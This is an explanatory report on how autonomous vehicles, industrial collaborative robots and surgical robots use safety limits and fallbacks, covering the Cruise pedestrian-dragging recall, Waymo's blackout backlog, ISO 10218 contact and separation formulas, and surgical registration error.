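The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that a stop should have to meet a minimum level of safety before it counts as a successful fallback. Without that minimum, a company can call any standstill a success. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, because a Level 4 car is supposed to reach safety without anyone's help.

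### What can remote staff do?

Companies that run driverless cars employ remote helpers, but most of these helpers can't drive the cars. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously watch the vehicles. They answer specific questions from a car, which can use or reject the answer. Only a US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

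*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares seven companies. Tesla lets remote staff take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, while the others mostly limit them to guidance. Several companies said that if the connection fails or becomes too slow, the car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, typically by pulling off the road. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

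The senator's report emphasizes communication delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad. Such delays matter for remote driving because a car at 10 miles per hour covers about 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds. They matter far less when a stationary car requests permission to proceed, where the serious delay is the wait when nobody is free to answer. Using a center abroad instead of an American one adds only about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, and a person needs several seconds to look at the scene.

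Remote advice can also be wrong. A National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Yet all seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. An envelope should therefore apply to all of a car's movements, including those a person suggests. Smith raises the opposite problem, in which the car rejects everything a remote assistant recommends and stays where it is. Someone then needs a separate, tightly controlled way to move it and must be able to see the car's surroundings.

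### When the fallback assumes the wrong situation

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

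According to Carrier Management's (2024) account of the Exponent report, the car slowed only slightly before it hit her. Its software then failed to locate her because most of her body was out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The left wheel ran over her and the car stopped. It could have stayed there, but the software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it responded to side impacts by pulling over. The car dragged her about 20 feet, according to IoT World Today.

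In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary", which could increase the risk of injury. The recall covered 950 units of the driving software, according to a separate NHTSA notice, and the remedy was a software update.

Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor impact to the door, but that was not what had happened here. The car's decision to pull over depended on the same software that had just lost track of the woman. Better fallbacks would not have helped unless the car could also choose the right one.

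A cautious rule would make staying still the default after a collision and require positive evidence before the car moves. Let p be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, H the harm from moving if somebody is there, and S the expected harm from staying put if nobody is, for example because another vehicle runs into the stationary car. Moving is better only if

p·H < (1 − p)·S, which means p < S / (S + H)

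If H is 100 times S, the car should move only when p is below about 1%. When a car has just hit a pedestrian and can't find her, p is far higher than that. Exponent's comparison with a human driver supports the same conclusion, because an attentive driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

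City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although one car may account for several stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). A California law gave operators until July 1, 2026 to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

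This kind of queue can grow quickly. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. Suppose each assistant answers a request in 30 seconds, so together they handle 140 a minute. Cars rarely wait long at 100 requests a minute, but at 200 the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a person. These request rates are hypothetical, but a backlog will grow whenever requests keep arriving faster than a fixed staff can answer them. Stalled cars also hold up other cars, which may then ask for help.

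One assistant can normally serve dozens of cars because the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director testified that the cars coped well early in the blackout and that requests for help built up as it continued into the evening. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars' design also seems to be at fault, because it included the rule that sent them to a person for confirmation. Waymo says it introduced that rule early in its deployment and is now adapting it to the size of the fleet.

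The two companies changed their cars in opposite directions. Cruise's update addressed cars that moved when they should have stayed still, while Waymo's gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Both changes can be right, because the uncertainty was different in each case. The Cruise car had not determined where a person was. The Waymo cars already had an approved rule for dark signals, and the extra confirmations could not be given fast enough. Asking for confirmation less often still carries a risk, since nobody will catch the occasional car that misjudges an intersection.

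A fleet also needs limits that no single car can enforce. An operator could stop sending cars into a blackout once the queue for help passes a set length, and have cars already there pull over while traffic is still moving. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed cars to park, and it has since introduced a way of ranking urgent problems. Smith suggests clearing cars that are blocking others first. He also points out that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communications, no car could have received help. A robot whose fallback is to ask a person for help therefore needs a second step for when no answer comes. For a car, that step should end outside the traffic lane wherever possible.

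### Switching back

After a fallback has taken over, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy. A delivery cart might stop when a person is less than 1 meter away and resume when the person is farther away. If its sensor has an error of up to 3 centimeters and somebody stands exactly 1 meter away, the readings vary between 0.97 and 1.03 meters, and the cart may start and stop several times a second. This shakes the load, wears the brakes and leaves the person unsure whether to walk past. Rapid switching can also make a machine unstable even when each of its controllers is stable on its own.

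The usual cure is hysteresis, which means separate thresholds for leaving normal operation and for resuming it. The cart could stop at 1 meter and resume at 1.3. For a sensor error of up to e, noise alone can't switch the cart back and forth if

resume threshold − stop threshold ≥ 2e

For this cart, 2e is only 6 centimeters, but a wider gap also allows for a person who shifts from foot to foot. Engineers can add a minimum waiting time before the cart resumes, but they must not add one before it stops, because that would delay the safety response.

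If the policy repeats its mistake, separate thresholds slow the loop but don't end it. The cart backs off to 1.3 meters, drives at the same person again and backs off again. A limit on the number of attempts ends the loop, and the cart then waits for a new route or for help.

A robot can reasonably resume on its own when it can measure what caused the stop and that cause has clearly ended, as when a visitor walks out of the sorting arm's cell. If the robot may have misread the scene, for instance after an unexplained contact or a scanner fault, it should stay stopped until a person resets it. The Cruise collision was such a case. Waymo assigns post-collision protocols to its Event Response Team, whose members have extra certification.

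The person has to inspect the scene before resetting the robot, so the reset button should be somewhere with a view of the whole cell. The reset should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the robot moving. Manual resets also take people's attention. If one power cut can make them necessary across a whole fleet, they create the same queue as the confirmation requests, so they work best for faults that are rare and unlikely to affect many robots at once.

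### Safe but stuck

A robot can obey every safety limit and still fail at its task. Suppose a quadrotor has to reach a point behind a wide wall, and its policy outputs a command to fly straight ahead at 1 meter per second. Near the wall, a filter that selects the closest allowed command removes the forward motion, leaving the quadrotor hovering. The policy outputs the same command in every cycle, so the quadrotor hovers until it runs out of time or battery.

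A more accurate safety filter can remove some needless blocking. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, an October 2026 dissertation from the Technical University of Berlin, tackles the cost of computing recoverable states for every new scene. The method starts from a distance that the robot can calculate directly and subtracts a correction for its motion:

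safety value = distance to the obstacle − correction

The filter treats a state as safe if its value is positive. A neural network learns only a correction, which can lower the value but never raise it. So no matter how wrong the network is, it can't label the inside of an obstacle the robot has detected as safe.

The network can still make two kinds of error outside the obstacle. If the robot is 1 meter away and the right correction is 0.6, the true value is 0.4. If the network outputs 0.2, the value is 0.8, so the robot looks safer than it is and may approach too fast. If it outputs 1.1, the value is −0.1, and the filter blocks a route the robot could have used.

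In simulations and hardware experiments, ground and aerial robots using Derajić's method avoided collisions better than those using purely geometric or hand-designed methods, especially when obstacles moved. But collision counts alone don't show whether a filter is useful, because a quadrotor that hovers in front of a wall until the trial ends also has no collisions. Experimenters need to report collisions, completed trips and time-outs separately, as the battery experiments did for hazards and completed tasks.

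Keeping a robot moving can serve safety as well as commercial interests. In San Francisco, stalled cars created a danger by obstructing fire crews and an ambulance. The best remedy depends on why the robot is stuck.

| Why the robot is stuck | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The policy keeps proposing a blocked movement | Back away, and give the planner the blocked region so that it finds another route | Longer trips |
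| The margin is wider than it needs to be | Measure the real errors and delays, then narrow it | Less protection against surprises |
| Sensor readings hover around the threshold | Use separate thresholds and a waiting time | Slower restarts |
| Too many robots are waiting for the same people | Approve common cases in advance and limit how many robots enter the area | Fewer human checks, and less service |
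| No permitted route exists | Set a time limit, then park safely and call for help | An unfinished task |

When the time limit in the last row expires, the robot should only enter a safer state or ask for help. If expiry loosened the robot's restrictions instead, the robot could get past any of them by waiting long enough.

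## What limits do industrial robots work under around people?

The limits for factory robots that share a workspace with people are the most fully quantified of any approved before work starts. Standards committees have set numerical limits on how close a moving robot may come to a person and how hard it may press on each of 29 places on the body. An engineer applies those limits to a particular robot, tool and job, and the robot then works without anyone approving its individual movements.

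### Who sets the limits?

The main standard is ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself in Part 1 and its installation in a workplace in Part 2. The 2011 edition listed ways for people and robots to work together but gave few details, so a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added formulas and contact limits in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the editions chapter by chapter in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that the 2025 revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066.

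The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and program, can now count as collaborative. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that people had come to believe collaborative robots were safe by design and took too few precautions.

The formula for keeping robots at a distance from people is now binding. The table of contact limits is still only guidance, but the binding text refers to it and requires engineers to measure contact forces and pressures.

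Three parties divide the responsibility. The manufacturer assesses the risks of the bare robot and documents its safety functions. The integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace, assesses the whole application, sets the limits and tests the result. This assessment must now cover 22 kinds of task, from commissioning to disposal, up from 10 in 2011. The user, usually the factory's owner, is responsible for operation.

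DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how approval works under the EU Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation is due to replace. The complete system needs a declaration of conformity and a plate with the integrator's name and address; the robot manufacturer's plate is not enough. German employers must then assess the workplace themselves and arrange regular inspections. DGUV recommends yearly inspections.

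Many limits are software settings, so someone could change them after approval. The 2025 edition requires protection against unauthorized changes. It also requires a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the settings. If an inspector finds that the code differs from the one in the approval records, the robot no longer has the approved limits.

### Keeping a protective distance

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from people that it can stop before touching anyone. A sensor measures the distance, and the robot slows down or stops when the distance falls below

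Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) defines each term. In this example, a person walks at 1.6 meters per second toward a robot approaching at 1.0 meters per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes at a constant rate and stops 0.3 seconds later.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
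|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Zd and Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m together |
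| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement. The specification assumes that people move at 1.6 meters per second when no sensor measures their speed. Bricher and Müller (2025) add in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* that the assumed speed rises to 2.0 meters per second within half a meter of the robot. Somebody running at 3 meters per second could still reach the robot in the example before it stopped, because the person and robot would together cover 1.45 meters in 0.4 seconds.

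An integrator can use one fixed distance based on the worst case, or have the robot recalculate the distance as it moves. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot in the example stops in 0.15 seconds and needs 0.79 meters, so it can slow down and keep working as a person approaches.

If a person with a stop button replaced the sensor, the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would increase the protective distance to about 8 meters.

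### Limiting the force of contact

Some jobs require the worker and the robot to be within reach of each other. Power and force limiting allows them to touch but keeps the force and pressure below limits based mainly on when contact starts to hurt. People tolerate brief loads better, so for most of the body the limits DGUV gives are twice as high for a brief impact, where the person can recoil, as for clamping, where the robot traps a body part.

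| Body region | Force limit for clamping | Pressure limit for clamping | Limit for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No higher limit |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | No higher limit |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | Double |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | Double |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | Double |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | Double |

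The forearm's 160 newtons is about the weight of a 16-kilogram object. To stay below a limit like this, the robot needs a speed limit that applies before any contact. Zanella and colleagues derive one by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the tissue:

1. Before contact, the robot is moving at speed v and the body part is still.
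2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force is highest at this moment.
3. By then, the tissue has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H). Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part.
4. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k.

Setting the two energies equal gives the fastest permissible speed:

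v = F / √(μk)

For the forearm, the published values are a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per meter and an effective mass of 2 kilograms. The specification calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so a robot with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The reduced mass μ of the robot and forearm is then 1.67 kilograms, and the impact limit of 320 newtons allows the robot to move at up to 1.24 meters per second.

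A forearm resting against a table can't recoil, so it behaves like an extremely large mass, and μ rises to the robot's full 10 kilograms. With the clamping limit of 160 newtons, the permissible speed falls to 0.25 meters per second, a fifth of the speed for a free arm.

Zanella and colleagues criticize the specification for lowering the force limit for clamping without changing the masses. In this example, the specification would allow a speed of 0.62 meters per second. According to the model, a robot moving that fast would hit a trapped forearm with a peak force of about 390 newtons, which exceeds even the limit for a brief impact. They recommend using the stricter calculation when a body part could be trapped.

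The robot's effective mass is also uncertain, because it depends on the arm's posture and the direction of movement. The specification's rule overestimates it in some postures and underestimates it in others. An engineer can check the postures along a fixed path, but a learned policy may move the arm into postures nobody has checked. The speed limit for a learned policy should therefore be based on the largest effective mass the arm can have anywhere in the cell.

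### When the tool is sharper than the arm

A force limit that suits a smooth, rounded robot arm can be far too high for the object it is holding. The permissible force on a small area is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. The forearm muscle has a pressure limit of 180 newtons per square centimeter, which is stricter than the force limit when the contact area is smaller than about 0.9 square centimeters.

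Suppose the arm in the previous example picks up a metal bracket whose edge would touch a forearm over an area 1 millimeter wide and 1 centimeter long.

| What touches the forearm | Force limit, clamped | Speed limit, clamped | Speed limit, free to recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, rounded arm | 160 N | 0.25 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Edge of a bracket | 18 N | 0.03 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The bracket reduces every limit by a factor of nearly nine, although the robot and its software are the same. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots raised this problem at a 2016 safety conference by asking whether an application is acceptable if a force-limited robot is handling a knife. The formula suggests that it isn't, because a blade's contact area is so small that the permissible force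 is close to zero.

Padding lowers the pressure by spreading the force, but DGUV requires systems to meet limits on both force and pressure. A large soft pad can meet the pressure limit and still injure deeper tissue or knock someone over. DGUV also advises against large, angular or heavy workpieces and rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx.

A general-purpose robot changes its own contact limits each time it picks something up. An owner can approve a list of objects or set the speed limit for the sharpest object within the robot's reach. If the limit relied on the robot's policy to recognize sharp objects, it would depend on the part of the system it is supposed to guard against.

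### Do the limits protect people?

To set the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 volunteers to find the pressure at which pain began. They set each limit at the third quartile, so about three-quarters of the measured pain thresholds were at or below it. Many people would therefore feel some pain at a pressure the table permits. The force limits are meant to prevent even minor injuries and come from a review of 180 publications. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from earlier publications.

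Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe most of the 2016 limits as provisional. To replace those limits, their team in Magdeburg tested volunteers between 2015 and 2019. One machine slowly pressed a rod against the body until the volunteer signaled slight pain. Another swung a weighted pendulum into the body, a little faster each time, up to 1.25 meters per second. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before an impact.

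The forces that caused pain were much lower than those that can cause severe injury, and no volunteer had an injury that led to an insurance payment. This is good evidence that a limit based on pain leaves a margin before serious harm. But physicians had excluded volunteers whose health conditions put them at risk, and a factory's workforce is more varied. Nobody tested the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions, yet workers sometimes lean into a machine head first.

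The Magdeburg studies produced a complete new set of limits, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition kept the 2016 values. Factories therefore still use values that Behrens and Pliske considered provisional.

Measurements on robots suggest that the speed formula gives only a first estimate. Bricher and Müller measured contact forces and pressures on a real robot arm and concluded that it should move at no more than 0.1 meters per second near hands and lower arms. That is less than half the 0.25 meters per second in the forearm example, although the robot and tool were different.

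DGUV's results from test devices that imitate the body with a spring also don't fit the formula well. According to the formula, replacing the forearm spring with the stiffer hand spring should raise the measured force by 37%, but DGUV reports that changing springs made only a slight difference. One possible reason is that the formula leaves out the push from the motors, which continues after contact until the robot's safety system stops them.

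DGUV lets integrators measure only a few contact situations if they have planned the robot's path well, and it calls for new measurements after the program changes. A learned policy has no fixed path, so a few measurements along typical movements can't represent everything it might do. The integrator would have to test at the highest speed and force that the safety system permits, in the worst postures.

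Injury records would be the most direct test of the limits. In older data, most injuries from industrial robots appear to involve a trapped body part, which makes the clamping limits especially important. But those data predate the 2016 limits, so they can't be used to judge whether the limits work. A proper test would need the number of injuries per hour of shared work and a record of whether the robot was within its limits when each injury happened. There are good reasons to expect the limits to prevent serious injuries, but there is no measured injury rate to confirm it.

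### Getting more work done at a safe distance

Strict distance rules can make a robot stop so often that it does little work. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter meant to reduce these stops while keeping the protective distance. The usual rule assumes that a person keeps walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second. The filter instead measures the person's speed and acceleration, predicts how small the gap would become if the robot braked now, and uses a control barrier function to limit the robot's movement accordingly.

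The researchers tested the usual rule and two versions of the filter on the same pick-and-place task, using the same recording of a person's movements. Each simulation lasted 15,000 seconds.

| Controller | How the robot avoids the person | Laps completed | Target points reached | Mean distance from the planned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | Slows down or stops on its path | 41 | 100% | Not compared |
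| Free filter | Leaves its path without a set bound | 994 | 62.9% | 3.8 cm |
| Path-keeping filter | Slows down, and leaves its path only within a set bound | 789 | 92.9% | 1.4 cm |

The path-keeping filter reduced mean path error by 63% compared with the free filter, the researchers' other version, and by about 51% on a real arm. Path error matters because a robot that swerves away from a person may hit a shelf, but it doesn't measure how well the filter protects people. The more useful result for a factory is the number of laps, which was 19 times higher than with the usual rule. The gain would be smaller in a workplace that people seldom enter, because the usual rule would rarely stop the robot there.

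The safety results are weaker. In a test on the real arm, the robot was sometimes still moving toward the person when the predicted gap was below the 25-centimeter minimum, because the person moved quickly and the robot couldn't reverse in time. The researchers conclude that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but that guarantee depends on predicting the person's movement correctly and braking hard enough. They suggest increasing the minimum distance, which would also reduce the number of extra laps.

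The test used a planned path, and the filter could slow the robot down or change the path slightly. A learned policy plans in short chunks, so a filter that keeps a robot near its path would have a much shorter path to follow.

### Performance levels and learned perception

A speed limit protects people only if the sensors, computers and brakes that enforce it work. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of such safety functions from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). At level d, a safety function has on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. DGUV also requires a design in which a single fault can't disable the protection, usually because two channels check each other.

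The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d. The 2025 edition keeps that level for most robots but accepts level b, which allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours, for a new class of small robots. Their arms weigh at most 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 0.25 meters per second.

A learned policy doesn't need a performance level if separate safety functions limit the robot's speed, force and position. Learned policies can therefore be used under the existing standards, as long as the limits suit every movement the policy might make. Meeting the standards becomes difficult when a neural network serves as the safety sensor that detects people.

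Engineers calculate a performance level from how often components fail, how many of those failures the system's self-tests detect, and whether one cause could disable both channels. When a neural network fails to detect a crouching worker, no component has broken, so a hardware self-test would find nothing wrong. A second copy of the network would probably miss the same worker. The error rate also depends on clothing, posture and lighting, so a rate measured in one factory may not hold in another.

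Bricher and Müller's experiment shows why factories might still want learned perception. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. A depth camera and a neural network located the person, and the robot slowed when the person came too close. The researchers compared four kinds of network with a laser scanner and with a robot that always moved slowly.

| How the system detects people | Longest delay | Distance a person walks in that time | Time to complete the task |
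|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 27.0 s |
| No detection, always slow | – | – | 35.1 s |

The best networks were more than 15% faster than the laser scanner. The network with the longest delay did as well as the one with the shortest, probably because it located people more precisely. Its estimated position error was at most 15 centimeters in any direction, compared with up to 77 centimeters for the network that drew a box around the body.

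The experiment involved one person, one task and ten runs per method, with no statistical tests. In some poses, a network failed to detect the person at all. The delays are the longest measured in five minutes for each network, but a safety function has to allow for the longest delay that could ever occur. Bricher and Müller present the system as a feasibility study and say it isn't ready to protect workers.

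Such a network saves time by letting the robot move faster than the scanner would allow, so missing a person can remove protection that the scanner would have provided. An integrator couldn't solve this by letting the network only add restrictions to the scanner's, because that would eliminate the time savings. One compromise is to let the network choose the speed at longer distances while a certified scanner always slows or stops the robot at short range, though this gives up some of the savings. Certified cameras may eventually offer a better option. Parma and colleagues report that systems with certified real-time tracking of people have begun to reach the market since a technical specification for vision-based protective devices appeared in 2022.

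## What does a surgeon approve before a robot cuts?

The surgeon approves limits for each patient, such as which tissue the robot may remove and how deep it may cut. Factory limits keep a robot from pressing hard enough to hurt anyone, but a surgical robot has to cut the patient. The surgeon's limits are the robot's action envelope, and they protect the patient only if the robot locates the patient's body correctly.

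### Copying a hand or carrying out a plan

Most surgical robots copy a surgeon's hand movements. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with one such system, the da Vinci, in 2025, according to Yee, Oh and colleagues' *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026). The surgeon sits at a console, and the instruments inside the patient follow the surgeon's movements. Nobody has to approve a plan for the robot, because the surgeon decides each movement as it happens. Surgeons also controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in a trial described in Cockerill's *World First* (2026), though they did so remotely.

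Far fewer robots carry out an approved plan. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
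| 3 | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with little or no supervision | 0 |

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their records, including all three level 3 robots. The count is three years old, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on it.

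Experts disagree about how to rate similar machines. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) uses a different scale and puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* puts dental robots that drill the jawbone to an approved plan at level 2. Ratings differ even on the same scale. Lee and colleagues rate AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, at level 2, while *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) rates it at level 3.

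A level is therefore a poor summary of what the surgeon has approved. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons work with robots, recommends stating each automated function's operating domain, required conditions, handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor. These items are similar to the parts of an action envelope, and a surgeon could check them before an operation.

### From scan to cut

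Bone milling is the clearest example of an approved plan. A robot that prepares a hip or knee for an implant typically works in this order:

1. Imaging. A CT scan gives a three-dimensional model of the patient's bone.
2. Planning. Software proposes a position for the implant and the cavity it needs, and the surgeon adjusts both.
3. Registration. The team measures points on the actual bone, and software matches them to the scan to work out where the planned cavity lies.
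4. Approval. The surgeon accepts the plan and the registration, and starts the robot.
5. Execution. The robot mills the cavity as a programmed sequence while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.
6. Interruption. The surgeon can stop the robot at any time. If the bone has moved, the team has to register it again before cutting resumes.

The surgeon approves one shape to be cut rather than each pass of the cutter. In waterjet surgery, the surgeon similarly defines the cross section of the prostate, the angle and depth of cutting, and the contours of the tissue to remove, according to Khanna and colleagues. The AquaBeam waterjet system can't operate outside those limits, and a surgeon always supervises it.

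### When the plan is in the wrong place

Registration gives the software a rotation R and a shift t, which convert each planned point p into a position in the operating room:

position in the room = R·p + t

If the shift is wrong by e and the rotation by a small angle θ, in radians, then a point at distance r from the center of the measured points can be off by as much as

error = e + θ·r

With a shift error of 0.5 millimeters and a rotation error of 1 degree, a point 60 millimeters away can be off by about 1.5 millimeters. If a nerve runs 1 millimeter outside the planned cavity, the robot could cut it while the software shows the cutter inside the approved shape.

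A safety filter that used the same registration would allow the cut too. The team needs a separate check, such as touching a known landmark on the bone with a tracked probe and comparing the landmark's measured position with its position in the scan. The plan also needs a margin at least as wide as the remaining error.

Bone keeps its shape, so one good registration can stay valid as long as nothing shifts, but soft tissue moves with every breath and changes shape when an instrument pulls on it. Khanna and colleagues describe STAR, a research robot that sutures intestine. It tracks the tissue with a camera and near-infrared markers, and synchronizes its movements with breathing. The surgeon chooses among its suture plans and can change them before the robot starts suturing. In live pigs, its results were comparable to those of manual keyhole surgery.

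### Tracking an eye

Laser eye surgery shows the same problem, with lasers that work faster than any surgeon could. Gumbs and colleagues explain that the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. In a programmed sequence, one laser then cuts a flap in the cornea and another reshapes the tissue underneath.

While the second laser is working, the eye can make small, sudden movements. An eye tracker measures them, and the machine moves the beam to follow the eye or stops firing if the eye moves too far. If the eye turns at 100 degrees per second, its surface, which is about 12 millimeters from the center of rotation, moves at about 21 millimeters per second. To keep each pulse within 0.1 millimeters of its target, the machine would have to respond within about 5 milliseconds.

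That figure is calculated from the geometry rather than taken from a particular laser's specification, but no plausible change to it would give a person time to react. The surgeon can still stop the treatment if the patient becomes distressed, but the patient depends on the tracker and the automatic cutoff for protection from a sudden eye movement.

### Limits on the surgeon's own hand

A virtual fixture is a software boundary that resists or blocks a surgeon's tool if it starts to enter a forbidden region. The surgeon still decides how to move the tool, so the envelope limits a person instead of a learned policy. *Touching the tumor boundary* (Connolly, Ungi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Mako robot already uses a virtual fixture to limit how deep a saw cuts during knee replacement.

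Their own pilot study applied the idea to breast tumors, which are soft, mobile and often impossible to feel. An operator inserts a tracked needle into the tumor and outlines the tumor on about 15 ultrasound slices, and software joins the outlines into a solid shape. The needle moves with the tumor, so the forbidden region does too. If the surgeon's tool pushes a distance x into that region, a small robot attached to the tool pushes back with a force of

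F = k·x, up to 3.3 newtons

where k sets the stiffness. The system checks for contact 1,000 times a second. The boundary includes a margin of 4 millimeters, which covers the 2 millimeters of healthy tissue that surgeons want around a tumor and up to 2 millimeters of tracking error.

Six people removed tumors from gel-wax models with and without the fixture. Only one of them, a radiologist, was a practicing physician. With the fixture, two of the six left visibly less tumor behind, and the others did about equally well both ways. The average resection took 13.9 minutes with the fixture and 9.8 without it. People also removed slightly more of the model with the fixture, but on average they rated the work as less mentally demanding. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the researchers judged the margins by eye and each person contributed only one final attempt per condition. The fixture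 is also a soft limit, because a surgeon's hand can easily overcome a force of 3.3 newtons, about the weight of a third of a kilogram.

A stronger result comes from a robot that the surgeon holds like a pen. In *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere, 2026), four novices had to hold a needle tip on a target under a microscope for five and a half minutes. They also had to keep the needle from touching the edge of a small hole it passed through, which was outside their view and stood in for the opening in a patient's eye. The robot could shift the needle relative to the hand, and used a control barrier function to keep it away from the edge.

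| Assistance | Time touching the edge | Average error at the tip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 0.36 mm |
| Tremor reduction only | 72.0% | 0.47 mm |
| Safety limit only | 0.2% | 1.11 mm |
| Safety limit and guidance to the target | 0.3% | 0.38 mm |

Reducing tremor with a filter made the needle touch the edge of the hole more often, probably because the filter didn't account for the hole and changed how the tool responded. The safety limit alone nearly eliminated contact but tripled the error at the tip, and adding guidance eliminated that increase. The needle had 0.355 millimeters of room on each side, and the researchers reserved more than half of that, 0.2 millimeters, for registration and control errors. The robot can move only a few millimeters, so it can't keep the needle clear if the hand drifts too far.

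### A tumor that changes shape

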